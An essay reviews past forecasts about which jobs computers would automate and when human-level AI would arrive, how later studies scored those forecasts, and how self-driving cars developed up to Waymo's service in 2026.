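Routine work was still growing in the 1960s, before most workplaces had computers. The later shifts were concentrated in industries that computerised quickly, and also occurred within groups of workers with the same education. The economists estimate that these shifts explain 60% of the rise in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998.

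The data also supported the prediction that industries with more routine work would adopt computers faster. An industry whose share of routine work was ten percentage points higher than another's in 1960 ranked, on average, 19 percentage points higher in computer use by 1997. But the routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation among industries.

This is good evidence about what firms did with the computers of the time, but much weaker evidence about what later computers would be able to do. The formula does not allow a computer to do any of *N*, so nonroutine work stays human by assumption. Similarly, if "routine" is defined as "programmable", nobody can refute the claim that computers do routine tasks, and the real forecast is the list of tasks classed as nonroutine.

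Autor and colleagues qualified that list, writing that nonroutine cognitive tasks do not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers and that the need for explicit instructions was a constraint "at present". In a footnote, they described neural networks as a technology under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Their example was speech recognition, which could handle words and short phrases but only rudimentary conversation.

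They had also consulted computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and they quoted a 1999 lecture by MIT's Patrick Winston, who said that reasoning programs "still exhibit little or no common sense". The economists built the experts' description of programs at the time into a theory that other people would use for much longer.

One of their examples of a nonroutine task, reading scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque, was already out of date. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues had described a neural-network system in commercial use that read several million cheques a day. It mainly had to read the amount, which is easier than reading handwriting in general, but it did this without programmers writing down rules for recognising scrawled digits.

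### The left turn

Levy and Murnane took the argument to a wider audience in their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*. It has a chapter called "Why People Still Matter", and the work they expected to stay human falls into three groups:

- Expert thinking, which means solving problems for which nobody has a rule-based solution, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar illness.
- Complex communication, such as persuading a customer, teaching a class or managing a team.
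- Physical work that depends on seeing and adapting, such as driving a truck through traffic.

Their best-known example is a driver turning left against oncoming traffic where people drive on the right. They concluded that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could replicate the driver's behaviour (quoted in Frey and Osborne, 2013, *The Future of Employment*).

Their expectation was understandable for driving, which is hard to reduce to rules. A programmer might begin with the rule that a car may turn across traffic if the next oncoming car is at least six seconds away. At 50 kilometres an hour, that is a gap of about 83 metres, which a sensor can measure. But the rule does not account for an oncoming driver who slows down to let the car through, a pedestrian about to step into the side street, or a wet road that changes how long the turn takes. Drivers deal with all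 this using sights and sounds that they could not list, so the programmer cannot write a rule for every situation.

Levy and Murnane were probably right that nobody could write the full set of rules, but their conclusion about computers follows only if somebody has to write those rules. Google announced in October 2010 that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves, although driverless cars then spread far more slowly than the announcement suggested.

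Langlois had reached a similar forecast in 2002 by an argument that does not depend on the limits of AI. He expected markets to push people into work that suits their evolved abilities, such as seeing, moving around and using judgment in surprising situations, while machines took the well-defined tasks. He thought building narrow machines, which he called "idiots-savants", would still make economic sense even if engineers could build one with broad abilities.

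He illustrates the difference between tools and machines with housebuilding. A carpenter still builds a house with tools, though small electric motors now drive them, while a machine makes the plywood. Each sheet is cheap because the machine makes the same thing all day. This argument was reasonable for metal machines, which cost more with every added function, but it worked badly for software. Training a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text, is very expensive, but the same model can then translate, draft letters and write programs, so its developer has a strong reason to sell it for as many uses as possible.

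### Frey and Osborne rank 702 occupations

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, agreed that the old boundary no longer held, because computers could now learn many nonroutine tasks from data. Translation was one example. United Nations documents exist in six languages, so engineers can compare a program's translations with those of human experts and see whether a change to the program improves its output.

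Frey and Osborne went so far as to argue that it was already largely possible to automate almost any task, given enough data, unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks:

- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots still had trouble identifying objects in a cluttered room, handling irregular ones and recovering after dropping something.
- **Creative intelligence.** Programs could easily produce something new, but programmers could not state clearly enough what makes a new thing valuable.
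- **Social intelligence.** Programs were poor at recognising emotions and responding to them, and they lacked the common sense that people rely on in conversation.

They expected none of the three bottlenecks to disappear within the next decade or two. To turn this into numbers, they needed to know how much each occupation depended on them.

They began by labelling 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine learning researchers. For each one, they read the job description and gave the occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all its tasks given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about. Taxi drivers, cashiers and paralegals got a 1, while surgeons, clergy and waiters got a 0.

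Next they took nine ratings for each occupation from O\*NET, the American government's successor to the dictionary that Autor and colleagues had used. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces represented perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts represented creativity. The other four ratings were social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. The scale for manual dexterity runs from screwing in a light bulb, through packing oranges quickly, to performing open-heart surgery.

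In the third step, Frey and Osborne trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new cases. Their method, a Gaussian process, assumes that occupations with similar ratings are likely to be similarly easy to automate. It gives each occupation a score *f* and converts that score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)). Scores of −2, 0 and 2 become probabilities of 12%, 50% and 88%.

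If an occupation is very different from all the labelled ones, its score moves towards 0 and its probability towards 50%. A probability near 50% can therefore mean either that the evidence is mixed or that none of the labelled occupations is similar.

To check the method, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this for a hundred random splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it gave the first a higher score about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Because the test used their own labels as the correct answers, the result shows that their judgments followed a consistent pattern in the nine ratings, but not whether those judgments were right.

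Finally, they applied the classifier to all 702 occupations for which they had data, including the original 70.

| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Application software developers | 4.2% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 69% |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 89% |
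| Roofers | 90% |
| Waiters and waitresses | 94% |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% |
| Telemarketers | 99% |

The classifier overruled some of the hand labels, which Frey and Osborne regarded as an advantage because it could correct their mistakes. Waiters are an awkward case for that view, because the researchers had been confident that machines could not do the whole job, but the classifier gave it a 94% probability of automation.

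Manual dexterity was supposed to protect a job from automation, yet its average rating was 36 in high-risk occupations and only 22 in low-risk ones. Ratings for finger dexterity hardly differed between the groups. The low-risk occupations stood out for their creative and social ratings. Autor and colleagues had used finger dexterity as their sign of *routine* manual work, so within ten years researchers had used the same ability to identify both jobs that machines take and jobs that they cannot.

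### What the 47% figure means

Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70%. These occupations employed 47% of American workers in 2010. Another 19% worked in medium-risk occupations (30% to 70%) and 33% in low-risk ones (below 30%).

Frey and Osborne estimated what share of jobs could technically be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they left out wages, the price of machines, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that might appear. Their figure still became famous as a forecast that almost half of all jobs would disappear.

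The 47% also depends on the cut-off. It includes all carpenters' jobs, at 72%, but no delivery drivers' jobs, at 69%. A reader who took the probabilities literally would expect more than a quarter of carpenters' jobs to be impossible to automate.

Another problem is that the headline was about the next decade or two, while the hand labels were about what the best equipment of 2013 could do with enough data. If the labels had been right, engineers could have automated a taxi driver's whole job almost at once by collecting data, and the only remaining delay would have been in deployment.

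Frey and Osborne knew that technological forecasts often fail and avoided predicting when engineers would overcome each bottleneck. As a cautionary example, they cited the 1970 *Life* quotation that Minsky disowned.

They did predict an order. They expected a first wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, then a slowdown while engineers worked on perception and dexterity. A second wave would reach management, science and the arts only after progress on creative and social intelligence. They therefore considered well-paid and highly educated workers the safest, and ended the paper by advising everyone else to acquire creative and social skills.

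### Autor names the paradox

In August 2014 Autor presented his paper *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* to a conference of central bankers. He argued that tasks requiring flexibility, judgment and common sense were the hardest to automate, because people understand these abilities only tacitly. He saw two ways for engineers to get round this obstacle.

One approach is to simplify the environment, as Simon had suggested in 1960, and by 2014 there were good examples. Kiva Systems, a robot maker that Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could locate themselves without having to recognize objects around them. Prefabrication simplifies building work by moving part of it from a muddy site to a factory. Autor counted Google's self-driving car as another example, because it relied on detailed maps that people had prepared in advance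 and was less adaptable than it looked.

This approach is limited to places a company can redesign, such as its own warehouse. A cleaning firm can't redesign every customer's home. Forecasters who rely on this approach should ask who controls the workplace and whether changing it would be profitable.

Autor was less sure about machine learning, the other way round the obstacle. His example was recognising a chair, where hand-written rules fail much as they do with cats and dogs. He reported that some researchers suspected learning from labelled pictures would never be quite enough either, because what makes something a chair is that people can sit on it. A program that only compares shapes might be right on average but still miss the exceptions that matter most.

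He found machine learning's results sometimes uncannily good and sometimes baffling. He acknowledged that other researchers expected more data and faster computers to fix this, but thought the technology would probably fall short of the more optimistic forecasts in the near term. He also expected many middle-skill jobs to survive in the coming decades, especially those that involve both technical tasks and dealing with people, such as medical support work and the skilled trades.

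Autor's argument about chairs is stronger for machines that act in unfamiliar places than for programs that label pictures. A program can name a chair correctly in a photograph without knowing what a chair is for, just as Deep Blue could play chess without knowing why people enjoy it. Knowing the purpose matters more for a robot that has to find somewhere for a visitor to sit.

He differed from Frey and Osborne mainly in how much he trusted learning from data. He also put more weight on the tasks left in a job after a machine has taken over others. If software prepares a nurse's paperwork, the nurse has more time for patients, and the hospital may want more nurses.

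### Tests against employment data

Economists soon questioned the 47% figure. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn pointed out that people with the same job title do different things, and that many in occupations classed as high-risk spend part of the day on tasks that are hard to automate. Using a survey of what individual workers did, they estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. The two estimates differ mostly because of their methods, since both started from the same judgments about what machines could do.

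In 2021 Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez, of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, compared estimates of automation risk with what happened to jobs in 21 countries from 2012 onwards. The estimates were newer than Frey and Osborne's but also built on their hand labels. Total employment grew in every country. It grew by 6% in occupations at high risk of automation and by 18% in those at low risk.

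So the ranking contained some information about which jobs would grow more slowly, and anyone who expected mass unemployment by 2020 was wrong. Neither finding shows whether the capability forecasts were right, because employers can leave a working machine unused for years, and jobs can grow slowly for reasons unrelated to computers, such as factories moving abroad.

About ten years after their original paper, Frey and Osborne reconsidered it in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They accepted that generative AI, which produces text, pictures or computer code on request, had weakened two of their three bottlenecks, because programs could now produce creative work and hold a convincing conversation. But they thought these systems were better at recombining existing work than at creating something new, and that meeting people in person would remain valuable, perhaps more so than before.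 They also expected the tools to help less skilled people more than skilled ones, which would increase competition among writers and designers without necessarily eliminating their jobs.

This substantially revises their 2013 view that highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated "in the next decades". If that means at least two decades, the earliest date is 2033. By 2022 anyone could use a program that turned a written description into a usable illustration, which gives a date error of at least +11 years for that task. The occupation of illustrator still exists, so anyone who counts only the automation of the whole job cannot score the forecast yet.

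### Which tasks fell early and which held

Most of the tasks that machines learned earlier than these economists expected involve words, symbols or pictures. Machines were already reading cheques before Autor and colleagues published their list. Language models now regularly do legal writing, which was also on the list. Frey and Osborne did better on this task, predicting in 2013 that machines would soon take it over. But they put writers, software developers and mathematicians among the workers safest from automation, and by the end of 2026 AI systems could write large programs and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

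Physical work in unpredictable places has been automated much less. Autor and colleagues expected computers to have little effect on cleaning buildings, and cleaners still do most of it by hand. Autor and colleagues were less accurate about picking, which they classed as routine. That is true of picking identical parts from a fixed position, but not of picking a teddy bear and then a bottle of shampoo out of mixed bins. Kiva's robots brought the shelves to workers, who still picked out the items themselves.

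Frey and Osborne's ranking placed writers, software developers, mathematicians and graphic designers near the safe end, and roofers, waiters and restaurant cooks near the risky end. Machines could do the central tasks of all four supposedly safe occupations before those of any of the three risky ones. For example, they could write an essay before they could tile a roof. This comparison is unfair to the ranking as a whole, because it picks out the worst cases in hindsight. The ranking looks sensible for telemarketers and data entry clerks, which were near the top of the risk list.

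The economists therefore only partly made the opposite mistake from AI's founders. Simon and Minsky gave dates that were decades too early. Levy and Murnane mostly gave no dates, but computers could often do the tasks they thought safest sooner than a reader of their book would have guessed. Frey and Osborne erred in both directions, underestimating machines at creative work and, at least for the first ten years, being too optimistic about machines that would drive, cook and build.

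Their treatment of programming shows how this happened. They wrote in the 2013 paper that large collections of code might eventually allow algorithms to learn to write programs, and that such algorithms would probably outperform human programmers. This was a good forecast, and it followed from their argument about data. But none of the nine ratings measured how much data a job produces or how easily a computer can check the result. The ratings did include originality, so application developers received a 4.2% probability of automation.

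## 2002–2019: researchers score old forecasts in bulk

Simon's and Minsky's forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so they are poor evidence of how often forecasters fail in general. Measuring that requires collecting forecasts without regard to how they turned out, then checking them all. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, did this for Americans' predictions about new technology. Fewer than half had come true or were starting to, and technical experts did little better than non-experts. From 2002, researchers scored lists that included forecasts about computers, and later they examined forecasts of AI itself.

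### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the long-term future, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight people with scientific experience in industry and universities rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as correct.

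The judges gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave some of their worst to the forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, but fewer than half were correct in each of the other fields. He attributed this to self-sustaining trends, in which a technology gets cheaper, more people can experiment with it, and their work improves it further.

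Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts did better than Simon's chess forecast alone would suggest, because the best of them were about wider use of machines that already existed. Offices could fill up with computers as long as prices kept falling, but a thinking machine required methods that nobody had yet.

It is hard to tell whether 45% is a good score. Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that there is no record of what other well-informed people in 1967 thought of the same 100 innovations. Some items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, were also so vague that the judges disagreed widely.

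Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than their score justified. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. That sentence is ambiguous, so Muehlhauser inferred what they meant from the book's second list, of 25 less likely innovations, which it calls even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each innovation on the main list should have had a probability above 83%, but only about half that share came true. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of the answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70% to 80% of the time.

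### Which methods and horizons did best

The Tauri Group, a consultancy working for the US Department of Defense, had its own analysts, instead of a panel, look up whether and when each forecast event had happened. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the first round covered 310 technology forecasts, and a 2012 extension covered 1,055, taken from 300 documents.

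The main results are in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which compared nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only two, method and time horizon, made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at identifying events that would eventually happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Simon's chess forecast fits this pattern because a computer did become champion, but thirty years later than he predicted.

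*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) applied the same approach to forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. Mullins and her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could check 435 of them. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's time span, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

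| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Describing trends in words | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 1 |

The last column matters because practically all the expert forecasts come from the Delphi study that Gordon and Helmer published at RAND in 1964, so the bottom row mostly reflects one panel's results. That panel may have attempted harder questions. The three documents that extended numerical trends scored 68%, 43% and 20%, a wider spread than between the best and worst methods in the table.

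Mullins found that the time horizon had almost no effect on the success rate, which was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer horizons. But her rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine, so similar success rates don't mean the errors were similar in size.

Both studies found that forecasters put events too early about as often as too late. However, this comparison leaves out predicted events that never happened, such as human hibernation by 2000, so the forecasts as a whole were probably too optimistic.

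### Too vague to score

Open Philanthropy had commissioned Mullins's study because it makes grants that may take decades to show results. In 2019, Muehlhauser reviewed such studies in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

One reason is that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 is hard to check because nobody said how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. It is easy to check a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and usually nobody planned to check their work, so they had little reason to be careful.

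Muehlhauser also criticized the study he had commissioned. The study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. For example, a 1975 document described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so the analysts recorded an error of 13 years. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, and that advice applies to both the 35% success rate and the ranking of methods.

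He also questioned how quickly accuracy fades as forecasts look further ahead. In Tetlock's research on political and economic experts, the typical gap between the probabilities experts gave and how often the events occurred was about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and about 16 for longer ones, mostly three to five years. Yet people often cite this research as showing that forecasts become almost worthless after five years. By 2022 Open Philanthropy had scored 743 of its own forecasts and found no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon, although its staff had chosen which forecasts to make. Neither result is evidence about forecasts 30 years ahead.

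### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied forecasts of AI specifically. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong read them and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He reduced a survey to its median answer, so a survey of 67 people would count as much as one person's guess.

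Only 15 of the forecast dates had passed, and all 15 forecasts had failed, so Armstrong and Sotala looked at whether the forecasts agreed with one another. Gaps of fifty years were common. They also tested two popular theories about how people choose their dates. They found little support for the first, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

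The second theory, that AI is always about twenty years away, fit the data better. The two researchers found that 21 of 62 expert forecasts and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The failed forecasts showed a similar pattern, which the researchers took as a sign that newer forecasts might suffer from the same errors. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the failed group was bound to contain few long-range forecasts. By 2012, for example, a forecast made in 1990 could have failed only if it placed AI less than 22 years ahead.

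The claim that experts were indistinguishable from other people became the study's best-known result, but it came from a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that marked whether a forecast relied on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Several people, including Good and Moravec, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong then compared the forecasts by type of forecaster.

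| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Each group contains few forecasts, but the groups clearly differ. "Always twenty years away" describes forecasts by futurists and people trying to build general intelligence better than it describes forecasts by AI researchers as a whole. These data can't show whether AI researchers were more accurate.

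Muehlhauser found another problem. In an edited version of the collection, three groups had made 46 of the 65 forecasts, or about 70%. Five came from early AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of Kruel's interviews had appeared on a website that MIRI created, and one of the futurists had co-founded MIRI, so its researchers may have mainly collected forecasts that were easy for them to find. The apparent habit of predicting AI in twenty years thus comes largely from people writing between the 1990s and 2012, and much less from forecasters repeating one another's mistake over six decades.

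### Why the experts looked reliable

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they repeat the same task and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting human-level AI is predicting a single event and may wait a lifetime to learn whether the forecast was right.

The two researchers also distinguished between grind and insight. Grind is steady work whose progress managers can predict fairly well, such as making computer chips smaller. Insight means having a new idea, which nobody can schedule. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematical problem. Few people would have tried to predict when it would be solved. Forecasters who expected AI as soon as computers became fast enough were treating it as grind, usually without arguing that no new ideas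 were needed.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated the comparison of experts and non-experts, as Grace had not yet discovered the mistake in it. They also examined five well-known predictions in detail. One, from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, was that ten people would make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. The workshop's organisers included Shannon, Minsky and the designer of one of IBM's first mass-produced computers. They knew better than almost anyone what computers could do and had broken the problem into parts.

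Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a careful reader in the 1950s should have trusted these organisers more than an outsider such as Dreyfus, although Dreyfus turned out to be far more accurate. Still, readers had some grounds for doubt even in 1955. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected such machines to think had to assume that the brain wastes most of its capacity.

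Another of the five was a set of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Volunteers who assessed the predictions found them surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate, which is a strong argument for having someone other than the forecaster assess forecasts.

### Five failures or one

People often argue that today's AI forecasts are probably too optimistic because AI researchers have been too optimistic before. The strength of this argument depends on how many separate times they were wrong. Muehlhauser found that excitement about general machine intelligence peaked between 1956 and 1973, whereas the boom of the 1980s was mainly about narrow expert systems. He also thinks that people exaggerate the early hype by quoting Simon out of context and repeating a quote that Minsky disowned. This leaves one major episode of excessive optimism about general intelligence.

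The forecasters within that episode were not independent either, since they used the same computers and many of them trusted the same kind of program. In 1961 Minsky said he believed that Simon and his colleagues shared his view. If heuristic programs had worked on larger problems, several of these forecasters could have been right at once.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If any two of *n* errors have a correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

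*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, five failures count as 5/3, or about 1.7. A hundred count as just under two.

Suppose a woman gives a new forecast a 50% chance of coming true, and holds this view as firmly as if she had seen ten similar forecasts, five of which succeeded. Then she hears about five forecasts from the 1960s that failed.

| How she counts the five failures | Her new estimate |
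|---|---|
| As five independent cases | 5/15 = 33% |
| As 1.7 cases, because they are correlated | 5/11.7 = 43% |
| As 0.8 cases, because she also considers them half as relevant | 5/10.8 = 46% |

Finding 95 more failures of the same kind would lower the middle estimate only to 42%. The correlation and the ten earlier cases are invented, and the result depends heavily on the number of earlier cases. If her first view had carried the weight of two cases instead of ten, the correlated failures would have lowered her estimate to 27%. Somebody who knows almost nothing else about AI should therefore give the old failures more weight than somebody with good evidence about current systems.

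The same problem affects the large samples. Mullins's 435 forecasts come from 16 documents, an average of 27 each. If a document assumes the wrong rate of population growth, its forecasts for many cities will be wrong for the same reason. A correlation of just 0.2 between forecasts in the same document would make the 435 forecasts equivalent to about 70 independent ones.

Selection can weaken the evidence further. The calculation assumes that the woman came across the five failures in a fair search. If a friend had looked only for failures, he could have found five whether forecasters fail 20% of the time or 90%. In that case she would have learned nothing about the failure rate and should stay at 50%.

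Selection also happens before researchers start searching for old forecasts. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic forecasts are more likely to be published. The 1972 survey fits the second point, because its answers were more cautious than the founders' published forecasts.

Famous successes are no more reliable as evidence. When Armstrong announced the 2014 paper online, a reader objected that it discussed Dreyfus only because he had been somewhat right. Someone correctly replied that the Dartmouth proposal is also famous and was very wrong. But a sample of striking successes and failures still leaves out everyone who was moderately right or wrong.

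### Which forecasters belong together

A forecaster who uses past cases has to choose a reference class, the statisticians' term for the group of cases similar enough to count. Armstrong and colleagues note that people rarely justify their choice, and give two examples in which different choices led to opposite conclusions. The Dartmouth organisers seem to have reasoned that they would solve AI because they had solved many other hard technical problems. Dreyfus reasoned that early successes in AI had repeatedly led to grand claims and then disappointment.

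The same choice of grouping affects how to adjust current forecasts. Grouping today's AI researchers with Simon and Minsky is a reason to move the researchers' predicted dates later. Computers learned several tasks supposedly safe from automation sooner than the economists of 2003 to 2013 had suggested, so grouping forecasts about writing and programming with theirs is a reason to move those dates earlier.

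The earlier forecasts may have failed for a reason that no longer applies. The founders of AI expected programmers to write down the rules of thought, whereas current systems learn from examples. Forecasts about current systems therefore don't depend on the founders' assumption, though they may depend on another that will look just as doubtful in fifty years. Today's forecasters can also measure progress over time, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on measured trends predicted dates most accurately.

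The lack of feedback has changed less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still lists the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. Armstrong and Sotala advised becoming much less certain about any date for human-level AI. The error in their spreadsheet doesn't undermine that advice, which is based on how widely the forecasts disagreed. Such disagreement is a reason to widen the range of dates in both directions, but only a weak reason to move the whole range later.

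## 2004–2026: driving and reading medical scans

Driving and reading medical scans are useful cases for studying why a particular forecast failed, which is hard to learn from the success rate of hundreds of old forecasts. Well-informed people predicted when both tasks would be automated, and the results have been coming in for at least ten years. Both tasks depend on recognising things by sight, so the economists' reasoning of the early 2000s implied that people would keep doing them for a long time.

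### From the desert to the street

In March 2004, the year Levy and Murnane published their argument about the left turn, the US military's research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, with a $1 million prize for the winner. No vehicle reached eight miles.

DARPA repeated the race in October 2005 over 132 miles, and five vehicles finished. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Its laser scanners could detect flat ground, but only at short range. Its software used that ground as labelled examples to learn what drivable road looked like in the camera picture, so it could recognise road further ahead without programmers having to describe what a desert track looks like.

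The third race, in November 2007, took place on the streets of a closed air force base. The cars had to cover 60 miles in six hours, obey California traffic law and deal with other cars, some of which had human drivers. Six of the eleven cars finished. Google then hired leading members of the winning teams, and in October 2010 the *New York Times* reported that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with only occasional human control.

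Within six years of the book's publication, computers were making left turns in real traffic. But a person still sat behind the wheel to take over if needed, and the cars had driven only about 1,000 miles without any intervention, which is about as far as an average American drives in a month.

### Dates that companies promised

Executives soon began to give dates. The errors in this table are as of the end of 2026.

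| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars within five years | Public rides with an empty driver's seat near Phoenix from October 2020 | −3 |
| Ford | 2016 | A ride service using cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 | −5 or worse |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | Not yet | −5 or worse |
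| General Motors | 2017 | A driverless service in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise charged for such rides in San Francisco from 2022 | −3 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Not yet | −6 or worse |

Brin did better than the table suggests if rides with a safety driver count, since selected families near Phoenix got those in 2017.

These are some of the best-known promises. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a longer list of 20 forecasts that circulated among executives in 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of them had fallen due by the end of 2025 and none had come true. Brooks keeps the list as a reminder of the hype, so neither his list nor the table is a random sample. Executives also had reason to impress investors and recruit engineers, and some may have privately expected later dates than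 they announced.

### Waymo's service in 2026

Google's project became Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by late October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*) and had 4,488 vehicles in November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In California alone, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, a record for the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

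Driverless taxis are a real business but a small part of road traffic. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June 2026. Adding the 33.3 million it drove in California over the next three months brings the total to more than 300 million, a distance Americans together drive in about 50 minutes.

Growth has also slowed. Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* projected that the same growth rate would bring a million a week by early 2026. In February 2026 the company reported just over 400,000. The projection overshot within a year, although extending a measured trend is often the best way to predict a date.

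Waymo's cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on the same kinds of streets. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes (about 3 instead of 58). The reduction is smallest, at 48%, for rear-end crashes with injuries, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

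Waymo produced this comparison itself, though from crash reports it must file with the government. The human figures leave out freeways and include an estimate of injuries that people never report to the police. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, and to doubt that the result would hold on an icy country road, but they are unlikely to account for a difference of 58 to 3.

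### What took so long

A typical American driver will encounter a situation that comes up once in 100,000 miles about once in seven years. A fleet that drives 33.3 million miles in a quarter will encounter it about 333 times in that quarter. A company therefore can't dismiss such situations as bad luck, and has to find them before it can train or program a car to handle them.

A long power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote employee to confirm that this was safe. They got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo had added the confirmation step as a precaution when it had few cars.

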